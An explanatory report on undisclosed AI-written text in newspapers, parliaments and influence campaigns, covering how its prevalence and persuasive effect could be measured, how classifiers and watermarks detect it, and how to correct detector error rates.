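# The scale and persuasive effect of undisclosed AI text in public debate

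## What undisclosed AI text is, and why it might matter

Undisclosed AI text is writing that a language model produced, in whole or in substantial part, and that someone publishes without telling readers. Newspapers print it, members of parliament submit it, private individuals post it, and covert propagandists publish it under the names of invented people. Most research on it dates from after November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that let anyone get an essay in seconds by typing a request.

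A language model is a program that continues text. It starts from the user's text (the prompt), computes a probability for every item in a fixed vocabulary of word pieces called tokens, draws one according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and computes again. *Authorship and the Politics and Ethics of LLM Watermarks* (Räz, 2024) gives 50,000 tokens as a plausible vocabulary size. By repeating these steps, the model can produce an article, a summary, a translation or a new version of text the user supplies. The user needs no technical skill, and smaller models such as Gemma run on a private computer, as *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026) points out.

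Influence campaigns used to have to pay people to write fluent text. *Elections, AI, and Influence Campaigns*, by Swed and Giemza, describes how the Russian campaign around the 2016 US presidential election employed hundreds of workers in a St Petersburg office to run bots and fake accounts. With a language model, each additional version of a message costs almost nothing. *Manufacturing Deceit*, a National Endowment for Democracy report on how governments use these models to manipulate information, lists cheaper and easier production among the advantages. The savings are limited to production, because a model does not supply followers or readers with time to spare.

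### How much, who speaks, and what the reader knows

The phrase "written by AI" is too broad to be useful on its own. The texts it covers vary independently in how much the model wrote, who appears to be speaking, and what the reader is told.

*What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?* (2026) describes a range of AI help from correcting spelling to reworking a draft's logic and flow, and a model can also write the whole text. Researchers divide this range differently. *Towards Fine-grained and Robust Detection of Human-AI Co-authorship* (2026) has four classes (human-written, low AI involvement, high AI involvement, fully AI-generated) and reserves the last for texts where the model received only a topic or direction and determined both the organisation and the wording. *A Faceted Proposal for Transparent Attribution of AI-Assisted Text Production* (2026)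 has six levels based on how the person worked with the model (no AI, autocomplete, a short prompt, a detailed prompt, a long conversation, an automated pipeline). The two scales do not match. A columnist who discusses a draft with a chatbot at length is one step below the automated pipeline on the six-level scale, even if every idea in the column is the columnist's own.

In practice, a text is best classed as AI text when a model composed all or a substantial part of its wording, which excludes texts where it only fixed the commas. Whether the model is also the author is a separate question. Räz usefully defines an author as whatever entity produced the relevant aspects of a text without merely reproducing them. Which aspects are relevant depends on the kind of text, so wording is relevant in a sonnet but hardly relevant in a weather report.

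The apparent author of an undisclosed AI text can be a real person, an institution (as with an unsigned article on a news site) or a persona, an identity the operator made up. Readers normally assume that the named author wrote the text, and writers who use models seem content to let them. *The AI Ghostwriter Effect* (2023) reports that users do not feel they own the text a model wrote for them, yet still declare themselves its authors.

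Publishers can disclose AI use in a notice on the text itself, in a general policy on their website, or not at all. Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025), in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, checked 200 newspaper articles that a detector (a program that estimates whether a model wrote a text) had flagged, and found that 96.5% of the writers had not disclosed any AI use. Of the 200 news outlets they sampled, 186 had no public policy on AI. A policy would not have helped much, since readers would learn only that a newspaper sometimes uses AI, not whether it did so in a particular article. "Undisclosed" therefore means here that no notice accompanies the text.

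### Hard cases

Not disclosing who wrote a text is not always deceptive. Räz compares it to ghostwriting, where readers expect the named author to have written some kinds of text but no longer expect this of others, such as celebrity memoirs. Each case therefore depends on what a reader would wrongly believe and whether that matters for that kind of text.

In July 2026 Bill Oliver, a Conservative member of the New Brunswick legislature in Canada, was giving a speech when he read out a chatbot's note to its user, introducing "a more natural, flowing version of that section". Ali (2026), in *Canadian MLA uses AI very unintelligently, goes viral*, collected the ridicule that followed. One commenter complained that Oliver had not bothered to write the speech, but politicians who use speechwriters don't write theirs either. The chatbot also seems to have been rewriting an existing section, which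 a person may have drafted. If the speech deceived anyone, it was about whether Oliver had thought about the words before saying them. He was still accountable for the position he took. But the public may be less accepting of chatbots than of speechwriters. Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts*, cite a survey in which nearly half of UK respondents did not support members of parliament using AI assistants.

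A post translated by a model is AI text in its wording, but the claim and the argument belong to the person who wrote the original. Usually this misleads nobody about anything important, unless the translation lets a foreign operator pass for a local. Statistics on AI text also mostly miss translations. When Russell and colleagues had a model translate 300 articles into 12 languages, the human-written ones still tended to be classified as human.

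Readers come to an opinion column for a particular person's reasoning, so they lose little if a model only polished the sentences, but the byline misleads them if the model supplied the argument. Outsiders can rarely tell which happened. Russell and colleagues ran a detector on 44,803 opinion pieces from the *New York Times*, the *Wall Street Journal* and the *Washington Post*. It labelled 0.11% as AI-generated and 0.85% as mixed, but they could not infer what part the AI had played in the mixed articles.

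Suppose an advocacy group has a model write each supporter a differently worded letter to a legislator. Every signatory is real and agrees with every word. The legislator would recognize a thousand identical letters as a form letter, but a thousand different ones falsely suggest that each supporter wrote their own. Taken together, the letters mislead the legislator about the supporters' effort and independence, though no single letter does.

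A network of invented citizens misleads readers about whether the speakers exist, and therefore about how many people hold the view. It does so even when people write the posts, as they did in the St Petersburg operation, but a model makes the work cheaper. Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) describes leaked documents in which the Chinese company GoLaxy appears to be using generative AI to build influence operations (organised attempts to sway opinion from behind a false front) in Taiwan and Hong Kong.

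### What it is easily confused with

Disinformation is false content that someone spreads deliberately, whereas misinformation is false by accident. AI text can be either, or it can be true. It can be false without anyone intending it, because models make things up. Russell and colleagues found invented claims in 41% of the newspaper articles that the detector had labelled as AI-generated.

Bots are accounts that post automatically, and the text they post may be written by humans. A person can also paste a model's words by hand under a real name. Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026), in *Detecting Synthetic Political Narratives in Cross-Platform Social Media Discourse*, note that methods for spotting bots become less reliable once people run the accounts or share the work with machines. Their own study looks for coordination in 353,223 records from Telegram and Reddit, using signs such as near-identical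 messages and bursts of posting. Despite its title, the study deliberately does not address whether a model wrote any of the messages. Coordination is not evidence enough of AI writing, because human writers can coordinate too, and looking for it would miss an isolated AI text.

Astroturfing is the faking of grassroots support. The invented citizens are a clear example and the thousand letters come close, but a speech drafted by a chatbot is not astroturfing. Deepfakes are fabricated images, video or sound that counterfeit evidence of an event, whereas a text contains only the claim that it happened.

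### The worry in five premises

Public concern is broad. Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, themselves sceptics, cite a survey of eight countries in which 84% of people were concerned about the use of AI to create fake content. Applied to undisclosed text, the common worry comes to this:

1. There is much undisclosed AI text in public debate.
2. Readers cannot tell it from human writing.
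3. It reaches real audiences.
4. It changes what those audiences think, or what they believe other people think.
5. Disclosure would remove the harm.

The volume of AI text matters less to this argument than headlines suggest, because text needs an audience to have an effect. A single model-written speech on the evening news reaches more people than ten thousand posts that nobody opens. Simon and Altay call attention the main bottleneck. They argue that the internet already holds plenty of poor content that goes unread, and that people mostly seek out what suits their existing views, so extra supply has little effect unless some demand was going unmet. An earlier commentary, *Misinformation reloaded?*, took the same view of fears about the quantity, quality and personalisation of AI misinformation.

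This argument is strong for fringe falsehoods. It is weaker for a column in a national newspaper or a statement in parliament, which already have an audience, and it barely applies to the thousand letters, which are meant for one legislator. Even people who study covert campaigns disagree about their effect on opinion. DiResta (2026) argues in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* that generative AI can raise both the quantity and the quality of foreign influence campaigns, but leaves open whether these campaigns influence public opinion.

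Suvanto and colleagues worry that undisclosed AI use erodes trust in politicians when it comes to light. This could happen even if the text is true and persuades no one. Russell and colleagues cite polling by the Pew Research Center in which 56% of Americans said they would feel less confident about a news article if they knew an AI had written it.

### What would have to be measured

Public discussion of AI text tends to mix up different quantities. The Regulatory Review's *The Regulatory Vacuum in AI-Amplified Influence Operations* (2026) cites three figures within two sentences: evaluators could not tell AI-written election disinformation from journalism in more than half of cases, bots account for roughly 25% of activity on Twitter, and there are more than 1,200 AI-generated fake news sites. A reader could easily but wrongly conclude that a quarter of Twitter is convincing AI propaganda.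 None of the figures measures how many people read an AI text or how it affected them.

Prevalence is the share of all texts in a defined collection that are AI text. A prevalence figure means little unless the reader knows the collection and the rule for counting. Suvanto and colleagues ran their detector on written statements to the UK parliament. Among statements from the first four months of 2026, it flagged 2.1% when it judged each statement as a whole and 15.5% when a single flagged paragraph was enough. Under the looser rule, it also flagged more than 2% of the statements from 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Euronews' *Politicians are letting AI write speeches and laws without telling voters* (2026) reported that as many as 15% of speeches in the British and Swedish parliaments contained passages by AI. However, the researchers had chosen written documents over transcribed speeches,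 and the Swedish figure never reached 10%.

Exposure is the share of what people see that is AI text. It can differ greatly from prevalence. If a model wrote 40 of a forum's 100 posts, and each of those got 10 views while each of the 60 human posts got 1,000, prevalence would be 40% but exposure would be about 0.7% (400 of 60,400 views). Researchers need view counts to calculate exposure, and platforms hold those.

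Whereas exposure describes what a reader sees, reach measures a campaign's success by the number of real people outside the operator's own accounts who get its message. If a campaign's posts get 400 views, and 300 of those come from the operator's fake accounts liking each other's posts, the campaign has reached at most 100 people.

Persuasive effect is the change a text causes in its readers. To measure it, researchers compare readers with a control group of similar people who did not get the message. They also need a third group that reads a human-written message on the same subject, since otherwise the effect might come from any competent piece of writing. They have to ask participants both what they think and what they believe others think, because invented citizens may change the second without changing the first. Heavy exposure does not guarantee a large effect. Simon and Altay describe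 a field experiment that showed about 1.7 million persuadable American voters an average of 754 political advertisements each over eight months, with minimal impact. The number of minds changed is the effect multiplied by the reach, so a text that moves its readers by two percentage points and reaches a thousand of them changes about twenty minds.

Two of the premises need separate tests. Testing whether readers can tell AI text from human text requires showing them both kinds, because someone who calls everything human will score perfectly on the human texts. Suvanto and colleagues cite an experiment in which people recognised 67% of human-written texts and only 32% of AI texts. They called about two thirds of each kind human, so they showed no ability to tell the two apart.

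Researchers can test whether disclosure removes the harm by giving two groups the same text, labeled for only one of them, and comparing both persuasion and trust. This test covers only cases where someone attaches a label, and the operator of a fake network has every reason not to. Even if each of a thousand letters to a legislator accurately disclosed that AI helped write it, the legislator would not learn that they all came from one office.

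## How AI-written text can be recognised

The claim that readers cannot tell AI text from human writing is about readers working unaided. People who audit newspapers or parliaments usually use software that has learned the habits of model prose from examples. Several AI companies now also hide a statistical pattern in their models' text, which a matching test can detect later. The two methods rely on different kinds of evidence and can give conflicting results for the same text.

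### What a classifier learns

A classifier is a program that sorts items into classes after training on examples whose class its makers already know. Human examples are easy to get, since almost anything published before ChatGPT's release will do. The AI examples have to come from a model, and what the researchers ask it to write matters a great deal. If the human examples were parliamentary statements about fishing quotas and the AI examples were essays on *Hamlet*, the program could sort them perfectly by topic alone, but it would be useless on anything else.

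To make a classifier learn from wording rather than topic or position, researchers train it on matched pairs of human and AI texts. Suvanto and colleagues took 1,400 British and 1,400 Swedish parliamentary texts from before mid-2021 and had a Gemini model summarise each one, keeping its key message. In a fresh session, a model then wrote a full text from the summary alone, so each pair had the same topic and position but different wording. They preferred this to having a model rewrite the originals because they thought a politician would typically start from a few key points. However, their classifier never trained on statements that a person drafted and a model tidied up, which are probably common in parliaments too.

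The simplest kind of classifier is linear. It gives every word a weight, positive if the word is more common in the model's texts and negative if it is more common in human ones, then adds up the weights of all the words in a new text and flags the text if the total passes a threshold. Anyone can inspect the weights to see which words most affected the result. Suvanto and colleagues think this matters when a flag could damage someone's reputation. When they used a linear classifier on creative writing, its decisions typically depended on many small clues. A single suspicious word, such as "delve", therefore counts for very little.

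Pangram, the commercial detector behind much of the research on AI text in public life, uses a neural network instead, which is usually more accurate but much harder to inspect. Emi and Spero (2024), two of the company's founders, describe its training in *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier*. They too pair each human text with a model-written counterpart on the same topic. They then run the partly trained classifier over a large collection of human writing, gather the texts it wrongly flags, have a model write counterparts to them, and train again. This extra round trains the classifier on the human writing that most resembles AI text, which lowers the false positive rate (the share of human texts wrongly flagged).

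### Scores for partly AI-written text

A classifier that labels text only as human or AI has no good label for a column that a person drafted and a model reworked. Pangram 2.0, which Russell and colleagues used for their newspaper audit, classifies a text in segments and labels it "mixed" when it identifies some segments as human and others as AI with high confidence. This works for an article with a human opening and a pasted-in AI background section, but less well for one in which a model lightly edited every sentence, because no segment is clearly human or AI.

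Pangram's EditLens gives a whole text a single score, from 0 for fully human to 1 for fully AI-generated. Thai, Emi and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *EditLens: Quantifying the Extent of AI Editing in Text*. They had models edit human texts, measured how much each edited version differed from its original, and trained a model to predict that difference from the edited version alone. A score of 0.3 estimates how heavily a model reworked the text, but it can't show who had the ideas.

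Researchers must choose the score at which a text counts as AI text. Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (2026) used an open version of EditLens to score a large sample of web pages and counted any page scoring 0.2 or more as AI text. The researchers chose 0.2 because it brought the results closest to those of Pangram's flagship commercial model, Pangram 3.3. The two models agreed on 96% of the 62,370 pages that the researchers ran through both.

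The agreement rate between the two detectors overstates their reliability. Most web pages are human-written, so the detectors would agree on most of them even if they flagged pages at random. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement (0 for chance, 1 for perfect), was 0.61. If the two detectors flagged about the same number of pages, each cleared more than a third of the pages the other flagged. Pew Research Center therefore warns against treating the classification of any single page as definitive, though the upward trend in AI writing appeared with both detectors.

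### How accurate the detectors are

The most useful independent test is *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), by the economists Jabarian and Imas. They collected human passages of several genres and lengths, had several leading models write counterparts, and ran three commercial detectors (Pangram, GPTZero and OriginalityAI) and one open-source detector on all of them. The commercial detectors did better than the open-source one. Pangram did best and was the only detector to keep false positives to at most one in 200 human texts without missing much AI text. The study, as quoted in CJR's *Pangram Dreams of a Slop-Free Future* (2026), reports "essentially zero" errors of either kind on medium-length to long passages.

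Russell and colleagues, citing the same test, give Pangram's false positive rate as 0.08%, or eight wrongly flagged texts in 10,000. The company's own figure for news is 0.001%, although the two rates come from different mixtures of texts. Independent figures matter here because two of Russell's co-authors, Emi and Spero, work for Pangram. The team also compared Pangram with its competitor GPTZero on 1,000 news articles, half of which Pangram had called human and half AI-generated. GPTZero agreed on 98.4% of the human half but only 78.4% of the AI half. They attribute most of the gap to how the two companies treat mixed text, so the detectors differ mainly over how much AI involvement is enough for a flag.

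Detectors in general do not perform this well. Suvanto and colleagues' review describes some detectors with near-perfect accuracy and others that consistently misclassify texts, and cites work in which general-purpose detectors did poorly while specialised ones did very well in their own field. Even versions of one product differ. Pew's open version of EditLens flagged about 1% of web pages from before ChatGPT, while Pangram 3.3 flagged almost none. A 1% false-positive rate matters little if a third of a collection is found to be AI text, but it could account for about half of a finding of 2%, so researchers have to correct the flagged share for errors before treating it as prevalence. Accuracy figures also go out of date, because a test on the models of 2025 does not cover later ones. Rewriting an AI text generally makes it harder to detect, whichever method is used.

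### Short posts, other languages and non-native writers

A classifier combines many small clues, so it needs enough text to find them. Studies that Suvanto and colleagues review found that detectors are more accurate on longer texts. This is a problem for research on political debate, much of which happens in posts of a sentence or two. The best detectors have narrowed the gap. When Jabarian and Imas tested passages of fewer than 50 words, Pangram's error rates stayed low. Fifty words is still fairly long for a social media post, though, and nobody should expect a detector to classify one as short as "Totally agree, time for change".

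Most work on detection is in English. When Suvanto and colleagues began, they found some commercial tools for Swedish but no publicly available detector or training data made for it. Pangram reports false positive rates between 0% and 0.10% for the languages in Russell's newspaper audit, but a detector with few false positives can still miss many AI texts. The audit's translation experiment suggests that this sometimes happens. Translating the English articles lowered Pangram's AI scores by 13% on average, and the verdict (AI use or none) stayed the same in 83.2% of cases. Agreement was at least 88% for Portuguese and Spanish but 74.7% for Vietnamese. In most of the disagreements, Pangram flagged the English article but not its translation, so counts of AI text in other languages may be too low.

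Detectors can be unfair when they wrongly flag one group's writing as AI text much more often than everyone else's. The best-known evidence is Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues' *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023), which tested seven detectors on 91 human-written essays for the TOEFL, an English test for foreign students, and on essays by American eighth-graders. The detectors classified the American essays almost perfectly, but on average they flagged 61% of the TOEFL essays as AI text. Many detectors of that time measured how predictable a text's words were to a language model, assuming that models choose predictable words. People writing in a second language also choose common, predictable words, because those are the ones they know.

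Classifiers trained on paired examples don't have to rely on predictability, and later studies report much better results. Jiang, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting ChatGPT-generated essays in a large-scale writing assessment*, trained detectors on essays from the GRE, an American graduate admissions test, and found near-perfect accuracy and no evidence of bias against non-native speakers. Emi and Spero also reported no such bias in Pangram, though they were testing their own product. The bias seems largely fixable, but this doesn't help people whose editors or lecturers use old or free detectors. Suvanto and colleagues cite two papers from 2024 suggesting that detection tools are still biased against second-language learners and neurodivergent writers.

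Better detectors still won't show whether a writer holds the view expressed in a text. People writing in a second language, for example, have more reason to ask a model for help with their wording, so a detector may correctly flag a letter to a newspaper that expresses the writer's own opinion.

### Can detection stop working altogether?

Classifiers depend on differences between model and human prose, which may shrink as models keep improving. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) proves a limit on how well any detector can perform as those differences shrink.

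Their measure of the difference is the total variation distance, or TV. Take any set of texts, such as all those that contain a certain phrase. A model's output falls into that set with some probability, and human writing falls into it with another. TV is the largest gap between the two probabilities that any set can produce. It is 0 if models and people write exactly alike, and 1 if their texts never overlap. For every possible detector,

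AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

where AUROC is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen AI text a higher score than a randomly chosen human one. Coin-flipping achieves 0.5 and a perfect detector 1. If TV is 0.1, no detector can do better than 0.595.

Total variation distance (TV) is the largest possible difference between the probability that an AI text falls in a given set of texts and the probability that a human text does. The texts a detector flags are one such set, so its sensitivity can exceed its false positive rate by at most TV. With a TV of 0.1 and a false positive rate of 1%, a detector can catch at most 11% of AI texts.

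The same reasoning also gives a minimum value for TV. If a detector catches 90% of AI texts and wrongly flags 1% of human ones, TV must be at least 0.89 for the texts in that test. Jabarian and Imas's results thus show that the writing of 2025 models was clearly distinguishable from people's, at least when someone simply asked the models for a text. This does not contradict the theorem, which describes what would happen if model and human prose converged but does not predict that they will. Companies train chatbots to be clear, helpful and polite rather than to write like a random sample of people.

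*On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) added a second reply, that any remaining difference between AI and human writing can be detected with enough text. Suppose the total variation distance (TV) is only 0.1 because some feature appears in 55% of a model's posts and 45% of human ones. An investigator could learn almost nothing from a single post. In 1,000 independent posts from one source, though, the investigator would expect about 550 with the feature if a model wrote them and about 450 if people did. Such a count typically varies by about 16 through chance, so a cut-off at 500 gives the wrong answer only about once in a thousand times.

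Pooling samples to detect AI text relies on the samples being independent and coming from one source. Sentences within an article depend on each other, so a long article provides less evidence than its word count suggests. The investigator also has to know that the posts belong together, which is reasonable to assume for an account that has posted a thousand times in the same style, but not for a thousand replies from a thousand strangers. For those replies, pooling can at best estimate what share are AI text, without showing which ones.

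### Watermarks

A watermark can work even as AI text becomes more like human text, because the company running the model deliberately adds a detectable difference when the model samples each token.

*Keyrings and TextOrca* (2026), a research post by the French AI company Mistral, briefly describes the version of watermarking that is easiest to follow, which dates from 2023. Before drawing each word, the program feeds a secret key and the last few words into a scrambling function, which always gives the same output for the same input, though the output looks random to anyone without the key. The program uses this output to divide the vocabulary into a favoured list and the rest, raises the probabilities of the favoured words, and then draws as usual. Because the division changes at every step, a word favoured in one sentence may not be favoured in the next, and a reader sees nothing odd.

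Someone who has the key can later recompute the favoured list for every position and count how often the text's word was on it. If a text has 200 words and the list always covers half the vocabulary, a person writing without the key will use a listed word about 100 times, with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 7.1. A count of 140 is 40 words above that average, or about 5.7 standard deviations (40 / 7.1). Chance alone would produce a count that high in fewer than one in a hundred million texts.

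The test is much weaker on short texts. A 20-word post with the same 70% of favoured words would contain 14 of them, against 10 expected by chance, and a count at least that high occurs by luck about 6% of the time. Mixing in human writing also weakens the test. If a model wrote half of a 200-word letter and a person wrote the other half, the expected count is 120 and the score falls to 2.8.

Favouring some words slightly distorts the model's writing. Newer methods avoid this by leaving the probabilities unchanged, on average, and replacing only the source of the randomness. Mistral compares this to producing coin flips from a secret number. The flips look fair, but anyone who knows the number can replay the sequence and check for a match, and an ordinary coin would match a given run of 12 flips only about once in 4,000 tries. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) uses the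 sentence "The weather today was cold and…", where "overcast" and "grey" would both do. An arbitrary random number normally settles the choice, but with the watermark, the key and the preceding words settle it. The pattern becomes detectable across many such choices.

A watermark can be added only where the model has a choice of words. After "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", the only right word is "Mathematica", so the model has no choice to make. Factual passages and computer code therefore carry less of the watermark. If Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, only corrects a letter's grammar, nearly all the words remain the writer's and the test may not detect a watermark. If Claude translates the letter, it chooses every word, so the translation carries the watermark even though the argument is entirely the writer's. A watermark is therefore a fairly good guide to who worded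 a text, but poor evidence of whose views it expresses.

Published error rates for watermark detection come mostly from the companies that developed the watermarks. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports OpenAI's results for its method, textGrain. At a target false positive rate of 1%, the detector found the watermark in about 80% of psychology passages of 200 tokens (roughly 150 words) and 95% of those of 400 tokens. Detection was substantially lower in mathematics. Mistral reports that its own method caught 91 to 95% of passages of 256 tokens at a stricter false positive rate of 0.1%. OpenAI found that textGrain matched or beat every rival it tested, but Mistral found that its own method beat textGrain, so an independent test would be useful. As of August 2026, Anthropic had published no error rates (The Next Web, 2026).

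The settings may not work across languages either. Li Xiang, the lead author of the textGrain paper, told the journalist 樊 (2026), in *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”*, that the method can work in any language, but that settings tuned on English need retuning for Chinese because its vocabulary and habits are different.

### Which companies watermark text

During 2026, the largest Western AI companies moved to watermark text, chiefly because of the European Union's new marking rules. Anthropic announced on 14 August that future Claude models would carry a watermark based on Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text method. By early December, Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* listed every model from Claude Opus 3 to Claude Fable 5.2 as supported worldwide, with a warning that several older ones may not carry the mark reliably under unusual settings.

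Google has had its own method in the Gemini app and website for longer, The Decoder reported. Massin (2026), in *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*, lists SynthID among the company's transparency tools but gives no details about text. Software developers can also access Gemini directly, but there is little public information about whether the text they receive is watermarked. In *Does Gemini API text output carry SynthID watermarking?*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a reply first denied that this text carries the watermark, but a correction made after checking "with the team" confirmed that it does.

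OpenAI was the most cautious. Its *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*, published on 5 October, describes text watermarking as an early technology with significant limitations. According to Rijo, the company planned to watermark eligible ChatGPT text in the EU within weeks but not elsewhere by default, and lets business customers anywhere turn the watermark on in their own products. An American who has ChatGPT write a letter to a senator will therefore, by default, send one without a watermark. Mistral did not publish its method until 2 December.

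Ordinary readers cannot yet use watermark detectors for text. OpenAI gives its detector only to approved researchers and expert organisations. Anthropic restricts its own mainly to groups such as regulators, media, fact-checkers and researchers. Each detector recognises only its own company's watermark. A journalist checking one suspicious post would have to apply to several companies and run several tests, and even if all were negative, the post could still come from a model without a watermark.

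Such models are easy to find, since anyone can download an open-weight model (one whose developer publishes its parameters) and run it privately. In *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content*, a study for the European Commission, Puccetti (2026) compared watermarking, detection and three other approaches, and found that none meets all of the EU's requirements. If a watermark survives editing, someone can change the text's meaning and make a company's model appear to be the source of something vile. Puccetti suggests a central service that would run a text through every participating company's test. This would help with the journalist's problem, but not with text from companies that don't take part.

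Classifiers remain the main tool for research on public debate because they work on text from any model, including models with no watermark, and on text written before watermarks became common.

### Human readers

Most people are bad at recognising AI-written text. In the studies that Suvanto and colleagues review, human judges were right 50% to 55% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. That fits the experiment described earlier, in which people labelled about two thirds of both the AI-written and the human-written texts as human.

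Some people are much better at recognising AI text than these averages suggest. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are effective and robust detectors of AI-generated text* (2025), Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, who also worked on the newspaper audit, hired readers to judge 300 non-fiction articles in English and explain each decision in a paragraph. Readers who rarely used chatbots for writing did little better than guessing. The majority verdict of five frequent users was wrong on one of the 300 articles, a better result than most of the detectors tested. None of these readers had received special training or feedback. They relied heavily on words that models overuse, but also noticed things that are harder to program, such as a lack of originality or an oddly even formality.

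The five readers in the study had favourable conditions. They were paid to read whole articles, knew that some were AI text, and had their judgments combined. Someone scrolling through political posts on a phone has only a sentence or two to go on and isn't considering whether AI wrote them. Still, readers who use chatbots constantly can often recognise AI text if they stop to look, while those who seldom use chatbots mostly can't. The number of frequent users has presumably grown since 2025, though their knowledge may become outdated as companies change how their models write.

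Readers can also use AI detectors. CJR reports that Substack, a newsletter platform, made a deal with Pangram in the summer of 2026 that lets readers scan posts for AI writing. One critic described the arrangement as "guilty until proven human". At the error rates that Jabarian and Imas measured, few human writers would face a false accusation, but those few would have no simple way to prove they wrote their own posts.

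## From detector results to a share of all text

When a detector flags 1.4% of a collection, the true share of AI text could be well below that or somewhat above it, because the detector flags some human-written texts and misses some AI texts. A researcher who knows how often each error happens can correct for both.

### Correcting for the detector's errors

Call the true share of AI text π, the detector's sensitivity S and its false positive rate f. The detector correctly flags πS of the collection and wrongly flags (1 − π)f of it, so the flagged share F is

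F = πS + (1 − π)f

Solving for π gives the correction:

π = (F − f) / (S − f)

The formula comes from medicine. *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) calls it the Rogan–Gladen method and describes it as a way to work out how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test.

With a flagged share of 1.4%, a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.1%, the true share is (1.4 − 0.1) / (90 − 0.1), or about 1.45%. If the false positive rate is 1%, the true share is (1.4 − 1) / (90 − 1), or about 0.45%. Both rates are realistic, since the best commercial detector has a rate of about 0.1% and its open version about 1% on web pages. A reader who sees only the flagged share can't tell which estimate is right.

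At shares this low, a flag on an individual text is also weak evidence. Suppose 100 texts in a collection of 10,000 are AI text (a true share of 1%), and the detector has 90% sensitivity and a 1% false positive rate. It flags 90 of the AI texts and 99 of the 9,900 human ones. Only about 48% of the flagged texts are AI text, so more than half of the writers accused because of a flag would be innocent. With the same detector and a true share of 8%, about 89% of the flagged texts would be AI text.

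The estimate is also much more reliable when the detector flags about 8% of texts. In *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber, 2026), Pangram flagged 8.2% of X posts by candidates for US office. The table compares that figure with the 1.4% example and adds a case with a less sensitive detector.

| Flagged share | Sensitivity | True share if the false positive rate is 0.1% | True share if it is 1% |
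|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4% | 90% | 1.45% | 0.45% |
| 1.4% | 70% | 1.9% | 0.6% |
| 8.2% | 90% | 9.0% | 8.1% |
| 8.2% | 70% | 11.6% | 10.4% |

A tenfold increase in the false positive rate cuts the low estimate by more than two thirds but the high one by only about a tenth. At 8%, the AI text that the detector misses is a bigger concern than false positives.

The correction becomes unreliable when AI text is very rare. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), a study that searched police crash reports for mentions of pregnancy, notes that when about one text in a thousand is a true case, almost any false positive rate produces more false alarms than true cases. It therefore applied the correction only to a subset where true cases were far more common. If the flagged share is lower than the false positive rate, the formula gives a negative share. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026)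 replaces such results with zero, which is sensible for one collection. But if a researcher corrects fifty newspapers separately and rounds every negative up to zero, the average will be above zero even if none of them used AI.

### Texts from before ChatGPT

Researchers can estimate a detector's false positive rate, f, by running it on texts of the same kind from before November 2022, when hardly anyone published AI text. The share it flags is the estimate of f and should be near zero. In *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive*, Atkinson and O'Bryan (2026) found near-zero flagged shares for 2021 in all ten of the American and Chinese government sources they sampled, so a constant error can't explain the rise they found afterwards.

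The check can also show that a detector's error rate is much higher than expected. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, analysed 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. They set their main detector, the open version of Pangram, to flag 1% of human text in a standard test collection, but it flagged 4.5% of English pages and 28.5% of bilingual pages from 2019 to 2021. An estimate that relied on the 1% rate would have classed over a third of bilingual pages as AI text years before ChatGPT. To check that the flagged pages weren't early AI text, the team ran a newer commercial version of Pangram on 20,100 of the old pages. It flagged two, neither of them among the 1,593 that the open version had flagged. The errors were concentrated on particular websites, which suggests that the detector was reacting to page templates.

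An error rate estimated from a few errors is uncertain. When Suvanto and colleagues judged whole statements to the UK parliament, their classifier wrongly flagged one from 2021, about 0.13% of that year's total. One error in roughly 770 texts is consistent with a true rate as high as 0.7%, so false positives could account for between almost none and a third of the 2.1% it flagged in 2026.

Their looser rule, which counts a statement if the detector flags even one paragraph, had a higher error rate because a long text gives the detector more chances to make a mistake. At 12 paragraphs per statement, about the British average, a false positive rate of just 0.2% per paragraph would wrongly flag about 2.4% of statements. Suvanto and colleagues found that rate for 2021 and 3.5% for 2022, nearly all of which came before ChatGPT. The correction assumes that error rates stay constant, but here the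 rate may have risen by about one percentage point in a year for reasons unrelated to chatbots.

Researchers cannot measure a detector's sensitivity on old texts, because those contain no AI text. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) measured false positives on essays from before ChatGPT but could not estimate how many AI essays its detectors missed, since nobody knew which later applicants had used AI. Researchers usually measure sensitivity on AI texts that they or others have generated, but the result can be too high if the detector was trained on similar texts. Visokay and colleagues left out one test collection for this reason, and the open detector's sensitivity to fully AI-generated English text dropped from 90% to 73%. Had they kept the collection, they would have underestimated prevalence by about a fifth. On texts in other languages, the detector's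 sensitivity was only 36%.

### Estimating a share without judging any text

Researchers can also estimate how much AI text a collection contains without judging whether any particular text is AI-written. Liang, Izzo and colleagues (2024) did this in *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* for peer reviews, the reports that researchers write on each other's papers. In the reviews for one large AI conference after ChatGPT's release, the word "meticulous" was about 35 times as likely to appear in a sentence as before. A jump like that across thousands of reviews is evidence that the collection contains AI text, even though the word can't show who wrote any particular sentence.

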